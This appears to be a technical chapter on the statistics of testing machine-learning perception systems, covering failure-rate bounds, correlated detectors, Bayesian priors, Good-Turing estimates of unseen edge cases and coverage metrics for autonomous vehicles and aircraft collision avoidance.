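Labelling errors can make the count of failures too low or too high. If reviewers overlook half of the detector's failures, a clean run of 30,000 encounters supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. If instead one label in 1,000 wrongly marks a correct response as a failure, the same run contains about 30 apparent failures. Reviewers can recheck those 30, but they are unlikely to recheck an encounter in which the labeller and the detector made the same mistake, such as missing a person in dark clothing.

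Careful labelling is also expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one image at €0.775 to €22.50. At the lower price, labelling one image for each of the 30 million encounters in the wheelchair example would cost about €23 million.

### Redundant detectors and correlated errors

One way to need less data is to use two detectors and treat an obstacle as present if either one reports it. The system then misses an obstacle only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent and each has failure probability q, the system's failure probability is q². A limit of 1 in 10,000 for the system becomes a limit of 1 in 100 for each detector, which takes 368 failure-free encounters apiece instead of 30,000. (The number is 368 and not 299 because the two claims share the 5 percent risk.)

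Gottschalk and colleagues calculated what this would save in testing a car's perception system against human drivers. Their most favourable estimate combines these assumptions:

- Human drivers travel 250 million kilometres per death, from German statistics for 2019.
- One image every ten metres is enough.
- The automated car must be ten times safer than a human driver.
- Perception errors may use up half of the acceptable risk.
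- The test has 95 percent confidence and observes no failures.

A single perception system then needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. The researchers assumed the required safety factor and perception's share of the risk, and their least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion images. With two independent subsystems, the most favourable assumptions give 52.2 million. The last figure depends on the unit of exposure, because the calculation treats failures as independent from one kilometre to the next. Applying the same formula to single images would give about 5.2 million.

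Correlated errors remove most of the saving. If ρ is the correlation between the two subsystems' failures, the system's failure probability is approximately

ρq + q².

For small q, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one subsystem fails, the other also fails about 1 percent of the time. The second subsystem can therefore reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most about 100, however good it is. In the favourable case, the number of images required rises from 52.2 million to 36.9 billion.

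Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations in small image classifiers. Pairs of networks that read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same data and about 0.58 when trained on separate data. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Giving each network a different view of three-dimensional digits lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. Training the networks to make different errors reduced it further, but at the strongest setting some networks became very inaccurate.

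The experiments show that training networks separately does not justify assuming that their errors are independent. They do not establish what the correlation would be in a real vehicle, because the tasks were simple, the error rates were high, and the different views were a crude substitute for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. At a correlation of 0.6, each of the obstacle detector's two networks would need about 22,000 failure-free encounters, compared with 30,000 for a single network.

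Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. An engineering argument, for instance that fog affects a camera but hardly affects radar, needs less data but covers only the causes of failure that the engineers have considered.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the team knew before the test began. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and when tests produce no failures, the details they had to invent can strongly affect the answer.

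Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the team wants to claim. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. This puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

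θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Evidence for θ can come from simulation, from the record of similar systems developed in a similar way, or from formal verification of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. For neural networks, Zhao, Banks and colleagues would add evidence from each stage of development, including proofs that small changes to an input do not change the output. They also allow the prior to be stated in other ways, such as an upper limit on the average failure probability.

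Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With 90 percent prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. With 10 percent prior confidence in the same goal, the requirement rises to 476 million. For the obstacle detector, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, the formula gives:

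| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free encounters for 95 percent confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 51,900 |
| 50 percent | 29,700 |
| 90 percent | 7,500 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method. A team that starts with 95 percent confidence needs no test, so its result comes entirely from the prior. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard way to turn expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and they caution that a small software change can make earlier experience unrepresentative. Until there is an accepted method, they recommend a prior that favours no value, which gives essentially the same distance as the zero-failure bound.

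The mathematics protects against invented detail in the prior but provides no check on θ itself. Strong confidence is easiest to justify for a conventional safety subsystem, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to justify it at the levels autonomous vehicles need. A reviewer should therefore ask for the evidence behind θ and for the result at lower values. Once failures occur, the method can also require far more miles than classical statistics. In one example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

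Updates again reduce the benefit. Suppose a developer releases a new version after a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original requirement because the assessor has replaced strong confidence in the safety goal with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

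Strigini cites an example from commercial aviation that he and Bev Littlewood published in 1993. They found that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence in a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour.

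## Estimating the edge cases not yet seen

The zero-failure bound applies to a listed type of edge case, but the obstacle detector will also encounter types that nobody has listed. Although its developers cannot test these one by one, they can use the recording to estimate how often such types will occur.

### The heavy-tail argument

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is an edge case, and compare two invented populations of edge cases:

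- In the 100-type population, each type occurs once in 100,000 encounters.
- In the million-type population, each type occurs once in a billion encounters.

Edge cases are equally common in the 100-type and million-type populations. If the developers find 50 types and fix the detector to handle them perfectly, they remove half of the edge-case exposure in the 100-type population, but only 0.005 percent in the million-type population. Driving further also helps much less in the million-type population, where the developers would need about 693 million encounters to see half of the types, compared with about 69,000 in the 100-type population.

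*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives two examples, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing shows each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each comes up once in 100 billion miles, so the same testing reveals only 1 percent of them. Fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

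A distribution of edge cases has a heavy tail if very rare types make up a large share of all occurrences. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that with a heavy tail, a vehicle may never become acceptably safe through road testing and fixing the failures found. It would also need to detect surprises and stay safe when they occur. In his later essay on edge cases, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", though he thinks the industry must take the question of how well it works seriously.

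The argument has force only if the real world resembles the million-type population. Koopman left this open in 2018, when he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. A recording can help to settle it, because the two populations leave different traces. On average, 100,000 encounters would give:

| | 100-type population | Million-type population |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases recorded | 100 | 100 |
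| Types seen | 63 | 100 |
| Types seen exactly once | 37 | 100 |
| Probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type | 0.00037 | 0.001 |

The obstacle detector's recording matches the 100-type column.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The last row of the table is the missing mass. The developers can estimate it without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

Take a type with probability p. The chance that it appears exactly once in n encounters is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, f₁:

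E[f₁] = Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The same type is absent from n − 1 encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and when it is absent it contributes p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters is therefore

E[M] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the first sum divided by n. One encounter more or less makes no practical difference, so

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n.

Another way to see this is to remove one encounter from the recording at random and check whether its type appears in the rest. The type will be missing only if it was seen just once, which is true of 37 of the 100,000 encounters. The estimate for the detector is therefore 37/100,000 = 0.00037, or about one encounter in 2,700.

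This is the Good-Turing estimate. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, trace it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick ones that others had used before, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know the probability that the current sequence had already been used. I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

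The denominator has to include the ordinary encounters. If the developers divided by their 100 edge cases, they would get 0.37, which is the chance that the next edge case is of a new type. Both figures are useful, but only 0.00037 is a probability per encounter and can therefore be added to a failure rate per encounter.

The missing mass also does not determine how many types are missing. A value of 0.00037 could come from 37 types at one in 100,000 or from 370,000 types at one in a billion. Ecologists often estimate the number of unseen species with a lower bound that Anne Chao published in 1984, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. If 18 of the detector's types appeared twice, the formula gives 38 unseen types and a total of 101, close to the true 100. In the million-type population, probably no type would appear twice. A version of the formula that works when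 f₂ is zero gives 4,950 unseen types, but the true number is nearly a million.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

In the 100-type population, the Good-Turing estimate typically misses the true value by about 0.00009 in either direction. The developers cannot rely on this figure, because they don't know which population they have. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds for every distribution. With confidence 1 − δ,

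M ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 100,000 encounters and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 0.0292, so the upper limit is 0.0296. This is 80 times the estimate and 30 times the rate at which edge cases of all types turned up in the recording. The second term depends only on the number of encounters and the confidence level, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters. Reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 620 million encounters.

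*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a later result by McAllester and Ortiz with a smaller margin, 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/n). For the detector this gives a limit of 0.0164, still 44 times the estimate. The developers can get a lower limit because unseen edge cases cannot be more frequent than edge cases in general. They recorded 100 edge cases in 100,000 encounters, so they can be 95 percent confident that the overall frequency, and therefore the missing mass, is below about 0.0012.

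*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that also adapts to the data. An imaginary gambler bets that the missing mass is below some value u. The gambler's money grows slightly after each encounter without a new type and drops sharply when a new type appears. If the missing mass is u or more, the bet is fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 5 percent. If it reaches that level, the tester can reject u. The upper limit is the largest value not yet rejected.

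The detector's recording contains 63 first sightings, for which the method gives an upper limit of roughly 0.0009. In the million-type population, with 100 first sightings, the limit would be about 0.0013. Unlike the ordinary zero-failure test, this method also allows the developers to check the limit after every encounter and stop once it is low enough.

Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users. They grouped the failures into 538 categories and set a target of 0.1 for the probability of a new kind of failure. Reaching that target took 3,045 sessions on average. A variant that uses a cheap, imperfect labeller for most sessions needed only 896 ground-truth labels (those the test treats as correct), but it took 8,943 sessions in total. An obstacle detector needs a much stricter target. Even if no new type appeared, showing that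 the probability of one is below 1 in 10,000 would take at least 30,000 encounters.

### Coupon-collector stopping rules

Collectors of football stickers have a similar problem. They buy stickers at random and want to know how many they need before they have every player. In the coupon collector's problem, as mathematicians call it, N types each have probability p per draw, and the expected number of draws is

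(1/p) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

Finding the last missing type alone takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability of that type on each draw. Seeing every type would take about 519,000 encounters in the 100-type population and 14.4 billion in the million-type population.

A sticker album shows how many players there are, but no such list exists for road traffic. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, get round this by adding an imaginary type:

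1. Sort the recorded driving into scenario types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and work out the frequency of each.
2. Add one undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, and scale the others down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws to find how many samples it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with 95 or 99 percent probability.
4. Stop collecting if the recording has more samples than this and no new type has appeared.

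They tried the rule on four sets of frequencies, one from American driving data and three they made up. The table gives the number of samples needed at 95 percent.

| Known types | Source of frequencies | Undiscovered type: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, highway | Invented | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, highway | Invented | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6, city | Driving data | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
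| 30, city | Invented | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these figures are close to three divided by the frequency of the undiscovered type. This is the zero-failure bound, with the appearance of a new type in place of a failure. The number of known types hardly matters unless some of them are as rare as the undiscovered one, as in the 30-type city, where the rarest have a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The two highway results of about 333,000 are 11 percent higher than the formula predicts, and Hauer and colleagues do not explain why.

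For the highway with 45 types, they assume a recording of 50,000 samples. It takes 46,561 samples to be 99 percent sure of seeing a type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, so they conclude that no such type is missing. They would need more samples to rule out a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.

This conclusion covers one hypothetical type at a time. Suppose 37 types are missing, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. After 300,000 more encounters, each has a 95 percent chance of having appeared, but the chance that all 37 have appeared is only 15 percent. The rule also ignores anything rarer than the chosen frequency. In the million-type population, no type more common than 1 in 100,000 would be missing, but one encounter in 1,000 would still be of a new type. The missing mass is the better figure for a safety argument because it includes every unseen type, however rare. The coupon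 collector's calculation is more useful for planning how much to record.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen frequency is hard to justify in advance and that real driving samples may not be independent. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

### Classes taken from the network itself

In both methods so far, people decide what counts as a type. Researchers in Bremen and Denmark have tried to derive the types from the network instead, for a system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets out the approach, and *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops it further.

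A trained network is a chain of mathematical functions that turns the pixels of an image into a result, here "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Gleirscher and colleagues start with an image that the network classifies as an obstacle and imagine changing it gradually while keeping the output exactly the same. All the images they can reach this way form one class. Two images belong to different classes if every path between them passes through images that the network classifies as "no obstacle". Peleska and colleagues calculate the classes with ordinary calculus, and also separate them by the kind of obstacle shown and by whether the network is right, so some classes contain only images of obstacles that the network misses.

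The testers then draw images at random from a large collection until every known class has come up at least once, and repeat this many times. From the results they estimate:

- the probability that the network misses an obstacle, with an upper confidence limit
- the probability of a false alarm, which delays trains but does not endanger anyone
- the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found.

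For the last estimate, they add an imaginary class, much as Hauer and colleagues do. The more images they have drawn without finding a new class, the rarer any undiscovered class must be. To be cautious, they assume that the network misses every obstacle in the imaginary class, so they add the probability of that class to the probability of a miss.

The method partly answers Ryan and McDermid's objection that human categories may not match the network's own, but it does not reduce the data needed to rule out an unseen class. Excluding a class with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 independent images. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that testers can draw independently from a large database of obstacles on tracks. For the result to apply to a real railway, the database would also have to contain obstacles in the proportions in which trains encounter them. Obstacles on tracks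 are rare, so a database of this size would probably include many staged or synthetic images, and its makers would have chosen the proportions.

The researchers also calculate a failure rate for the whole system. Their target is less than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours, which they consider tolerable for freight trains because a collision endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They conclude that cameras alone could meet this target at speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour, using three modules with two detection channels each. The calculation comes from a model with assumed values and holds only if the channels fail independently.

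To check whether two channels err independently, Peleska and colleagues propose comparing the pixels on which each channel bases its decision. They treat the errors as independent if the two sets of pixels are statistically unrelated. This inference is doubtful, because two channels can look at different parts of a dark, blurred image and both miss the obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues also found that separately trained networks made strongly correlated errors, which is another reason to measure the errors directly.

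### A bound on undiscovered defects

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) ask what share of users would run into an undiscovered defect if a developer released a program now. They treat each encounter in a beta test as a random draw from the population of users, and each defect as a type. Their answer is s/n, where s is the number of defects seen exactly once and n is the number of encounters.

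This is the Good-Turing estimate again, with a new argument for treating it as an upper bound. The argument assumes that every defect seen once comes from an endless supply of defects so rare that none would ever appear twice. Given the data, the most likely rate at which such defects appear is s/n. In practice, some of the defects seen once are fairly common and just happened to appear only once, so s/n is too high on average.

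The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the mean estimate was 0.293 and the true value was 0.277. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of the simulated samples, and in 57 percent with 50 encounters. A developer has only one sample, and in tests of this size its estimate would be too low almost half the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that a developer can add a margin for sampling error, which again results in the loose limits described above.

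Their assumptions only partly fit a perception network. They require real encounters with every repeat counted. A recording of normal operation can supply these, but a public incident database usually can't, because most defects get a single report however many people run into them. However, while a program can record its own crash automatically, a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no error message, so somebody has to find the miss. Every type that reviewers overlook makes s/n smaller.

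The encounters must also come from one fixed population. For software, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that an estimate needs no extra allowance for defects hidden behind other defects, because only users who get past the first defect can reach them. This holds until the developer repairs a common defect. Many users may then reach a new one behind it that the earlier estimate does not include. A perception network has the same problem if the types being counted are its own failures, because retraining can create new ones. If the types are situations on the road, such as a person in a wheelchair at night, retraining does not change how often they occur, and the estimate remains valid as long as traffic stays the same.

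For the obstacle detector, s/n is a reasonable estimate of how often unlisted situations will occur, but it is not a safe upper bound.

### The definition of a type

All these estimates depend on how finely the developers divide edge cases into types. When the second analyst split "pedestrian at night" by clothing and posture, the number of types seen once rose from 37 to 42, which raised the estimated missing mass from 0.00037 to 0.00042. Putting all 100 recorded edge cases into a single type would give an estimate of zero, while treating each as its own type would give 0.001 and make the 100-type population indistinguishable from the million-type population.

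*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect in recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. It measures the share of operation that falls into states with too few examples. Defining one state for each activity, such as walking, gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of the movement made 78. The share in states with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

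With a still finer division of another set of recordings, 95 percent of operation fell into states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The match is weak evidence, because a coarser or finer division would have changed either percentage. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies. A state with no examples has an observed frequency of zero, so the results don't account for states that nobody has seen.

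A type is useful for this purpose if good performance on some of its examples is evidence of good performance on the rest. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already made would not have prevented it. Merging types seen only once lowers the estimated missing mass, which is another reason to settle the list of types early.

### Why synthetic samples cannot supply the estimate

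The Good-Turing estimate applies to the process that produced the sample, such as a fleet's normal operation. Repeated recordings of one event distort the estimate. If the camera passes the same overturned trailer ten times, a type that should count as seen once is counted ten times and drops out of f₁. The developers should count these recordings as a single sighting.

Now suppose they render each of the 63 known types 1,000 times. No type appears exactly once among the 63,000 images, so the estimated missing mass is zero. This is correct for the generator, which will not produce a type outside its list, but it doesn't measure how often unseen types occur on the road. Mixing the images with the real recording would be worse, because every type would then have at least 1,000 examples, and the 37 types seen only once, on which the estimate depends, would no longer count as single sightings.

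Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe a similar difference in software testing. Some testers apply the same formula to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The result is the chance that the tool will find a new defect, which depends on how the tool generates inputs, not on what users do.

Li and colleagues allow the test sample to differ from real operation, provided the tester knows the ratio between the real and the test frequency of every input and that ratio has an upper limit. For example, a team that deliberately records ten times as much night driving as its vehicles will do can give each new type found at night a tenth of the weight. A generator meets neither condition for unlisted types. Nobody knows how often such a type occurs on the road, and if the generator never produces it, its test frequency is zero and the ratio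 has no limit.

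## Measuring coverage over a chosen set of conditions

The Good-Turing estimate does not give the number of edge-case types, so it cannot supply the denominator of a coverage percentage. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage by comparing a data set with all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD, and that total is also unknown.

Developers usually work around the denominator problem by picking a finite set of conditions, dividing each into a few values, and counting how many of the possible combinations their tests have reached. The total number of combinations gives an exact denominator, but it depends on which conditions they picked and how finely they divided them.

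### Combinations, pairs and triples

Suppose a team describes an ODD by ten conditions with four values each. One condition might be light, with the values day, dusk, lit night and unlit night. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, too many to stage on a track and a lot to render and check.

Covering every pair of values takes fewer tests than covering every combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 value pairs. For triples, the total is 120 × 64 = 7,680. A single test covers 45 value pairs, one for each pair of conditions, so the team needs far fewer than 720 tests. It needs at least 16, because a test can include only one of the 16 value pairs for any two conditions. An eleventh condition would quadruple the number of combinations to about 4.2 million but raise the number of value pairs only to 880.

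Testers of computer hardware have long used this method, known as combinatorial testing. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned it into a metric for the data used with neural networks. Their k-projection coverage looks at every group of k conditions and ignores the others. Each possible combination of values within a group is a cell, and each cell has a weight, the number of examples it should contain. The metric is

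coverage = Σ min(examples in the cell, weight of the cell) / Σ weight of the cell,

where both sums include every feasible cell of every group. Once a cell has enough examples, further ones add nothing, so a team cannot raise its score by recording more sunny afternoons.

The obstacle detector provides a case small enough to work by hand. Take three conditions with two values each: light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and obstacle (object or person). There are eight combinations and 12 value pairs. With all weights set to 1, four tests cover every pair:

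| Test | Light | Weather | Obstacle | Pairs covered so far | Combinations covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Object | 3 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Person | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Person | 9 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Object | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |

The same four tests give 100 percent coverage for k = 2 and 50 percent for k = 3. None of them shows a person at night in the rain. A detector that fails only on that combination would pass all four, so pair coverage is a good guide only if failures depend on no more than two of the listed conditions.

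Experts can use weights to require more examples of important cells. In the version that Cheng and colleagues mainly use, each value has a weight, and a cell's weight is the product of its values' weights. If night has a weight of 3, a person has a weight of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1, the team needs six examples of a person at night. The 12 pairs now require 26 examples, and the coverage of the same four tests drops from 100 to 46 percent. These weights express an expert's opinion of importance, so they can't replace the operational profile.

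Constraints remove impossible cells, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, but they make the denominator harder to calculate. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for full combinations, calculating it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. For a fixed k, a computer only has to check whether each small cell is possible, and the number of checks grows polynomially with the number of conditions. Finding the fewest extra tests is easy for k = 1. For k = 3, even deciding whether one more test could raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

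Their prototype therefore adds one scenario at a time, using an optimisation program to find the one that covers the most new cells. It then renders the scenario in a driving simulator and can pass the result through a generative network to make it look more realistic. In their example, six conditions, such as the weather and the presence of an oncoming car, have 69 feasible value pairs, and five existing images and six synthetic ones covered them all. Those 11 images can cover at most 15 percent of the 72 feasible combinations of all six conditions. The example shows that a tool can fill the cells with only a few new images, but they did not test whether those images exposed any failures in a detector.

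### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center faced a stricter requirement. Europe's aviation regulator expects tests of a learned component to cover its whole ODD, and Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, interpret this as covering every cell. They applied their method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five variables describe its ODD:

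- the difference in altitude, up to 1,500 feet either way, in 100 intervals of 30 feet
- the aircraft's own vertical speed, up to 3,200 feet per minute either way, in 32 intervals
- the intruder's vertical speed, also in 32 intervals
- the time until the two aircraft are closest, up to 60 seconds, in 60 intervals
- the previous advice to the pilot, which has nine possible values.

Multiplying these numbers gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers then fixed two variables at a single value each. They fixed the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. They also fixed the previous advice, reasoning that it keeps the system's advice consistent from one second to the next and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

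Next they removed cells that they considered impossible or harmless. A near miss requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb or descend 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left, an altitude difference above 633 feet is too large for a near miss. In general, the limit in feet is

100 + 53.3 × seconds remaining,

which reaches the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, these two rules cut the number of cells by 60 percent, to 76,416.

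Finally, they counted the cells reached by 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The first row of this table is calculated from their figures, and it is a range because each covered cell could contain anywhere from one to all nine values of the previous advice.

| Set of cells | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | 6,455 to 58,095 | 0.01 to 0.11% |
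| Two variables fixed | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing impossible and harmless cells | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

All three percentages describe the same data. Fixing a variable merges cells, and a merged cell counts as covered if the data reach any part of it. This can raise the percentage but never lower it, and widening the intervals has the same effect. Removing cells can raise or lower the percentage. Here it fell because the removed cells included 4,454 of the 6,455 covered cells. If the researchers had removed the same number of cells, all of them uncovered, coverage would have risen to 8.4 percent.

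The number of cells still to be tested fell from 185,545 to 74,415, so the lower percentage in the last row does not mean that the team is further from its goal. Low coverage is also unsurprising, because nobody had designed the earlier simulations to cover the ODD.

Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the fixed variables. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the aircraft can approach each other twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. An encounter at 1,000 feet, which the method removes, could then end in a near miss. The researchers give the adjustment for this case, but the rule about aircraft moving apart would need one too, because when an aircraft below an intruder descends, the gap still shrinks if the intruder descends faster.

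Another weakness of that rule is that it classifies an encounter as harmless from the aircraft's current motion, which the system under test can change. If the network wrongly directs a descending pilot to climb towards the intruder, it creates the danger, and the reduced set contains no test that would reveal the error.

Reducing the previous advice to a single value could hide even more. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the open-source version of the system consists of nine separate networks, one for each value of the previous advice. With that variable fixed, testing a cell in any one network counts as covering it in all nine, so a team could report 100 percent coverage without running the other eight. Restoring the variable would give 687,744 cells, which would be a better total for a safety argument about the whole system.

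### Coverage of recorded driving

Road traffic has no equally short list of variables, so developers usually count types of scenario. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask separately whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover what is in the recordings. They tried their metrics on drone footage of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways.

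For the ODD, they use a tag-based metric. A program sorts the recording into scenario categories, such as a car cutting in, and attaches tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N is the number of scenarios in a category that have a certain tag, and the developers want at least n of each, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

This has the same form as k-projection coverage, where each cell is a combination of a tag and a category, and n is its weight. Ten categories and 18 tags gave 180 cells. Coverage was 100 percent for n = 10, since even the rarest combination occurred 12 times. For n = 100, it was 96.6 percent, calculated from the published counts. But the tags described only vehicles, their positions and their movements, so full coverage of the cells is no evidence about coverage of rain or darkness.

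De Gelder and colleagues measure how much of the recordings the categories cover with a time-based metric, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. This share was about 75 percent. In the remaining 25 percent, either no other vehicle was in view or none was doing anything on the list of categories. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring the share to 100 percent (the ego vehicle is the one whose surroundings the scenario describes). Replacing the whole list with two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also bring it to 100 percent, but would lose nearly all the useful information.

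An actor-based metric, which measures the share of nearby vehicles that have a main part in some scenario, is harder to satisfy with vague categories. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, it reached 100 percent only within ten metres, and fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes. Both metrics also depend on the program that detects the scenarios, and coverage goes up if that program reports cut-ins that never happened.

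Despite these weaknesses, metrics of this second kind can help reveal types of situation that nobody has listed, which a count over ODD conditions cannot do. An unexplained stretch of recording may contain one. The obstacle detector's developers could search such stretches for new edge cases, though they would find only those their vehicles have already met.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a later review, sorts coverage metrics by two requirements that Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015: a metric should give a percentage, and 100 percent should be achievable in practice. Several metrics fail. One counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a recording, but the total number of sequences is unknown. Another estimates the total by fitting a curve to the growth in coverage as data accumulate, and would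 reach 100 percent only with infinite data. The metrics that meet both requirements use a total chosen in advance, for example a list of states the vehicle must reach. Meeting the requirements makes a metric practical for deciding when to stop testing, but metrics that leave out unknown situations are more likely to meet them.

### Checking every input

Sampling is unnecessary if a system has few enough possible inputs to test them all. Christensen and colleagues did this for VerticalCAS and a related system that advises pilots to turn left or right. The correct advice for both comes from large tables, calculated in advance. Tables for the full collision-avoidance systems are too big for the computers in current aircraft, so researchers train small neural networks to reproduce the advice. The networks make some mistakes, which a "safety net" corrects:

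1. Run the network on every grid point, meaning every listed combination of input values.
2. Compare its advice with the table.
3. Wherever they differ, store the correct advice in a smaller table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and look it up in the smaller table. If it isn't there, use the network.

For VerticalCAS, the nine networks have 4,053,465 grid points each, or about 36.5 million in total. On average they gave the correct advice at 97.8 percent of the points. The smaller table covers the remaining errors, roughly 800,000, so the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. It takes up 223 megabytes and needs about 46 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor, while the aircraft requires one answer per second. The networks were tested on the same points they were trained on. This is harmless here because there are no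 other points to generalise to, though it would be a serious flaw in most machine-learning research.

The guarantee has limits. The system rounds between grid points, whereas the original design interpolates between neighbouring points. "Correct" also means only that the advice matches the table, so any mistake in the table remains. The total number of conditions depends on the chosen grid. This grid has wider ranges of altitude and vertical speed than the one in the coverage study but stops at 40 seconds instead of 60, so researchers at the same institute got two different totals for the same system in the same year.

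A camera-based detector has far too many possible inputs for this method. Even an eight-by-eight image whose pixels are each black or white has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, possible versions. Checking a million per second would take about 585,000 years, and a real camera has millions of pixels in many shades.

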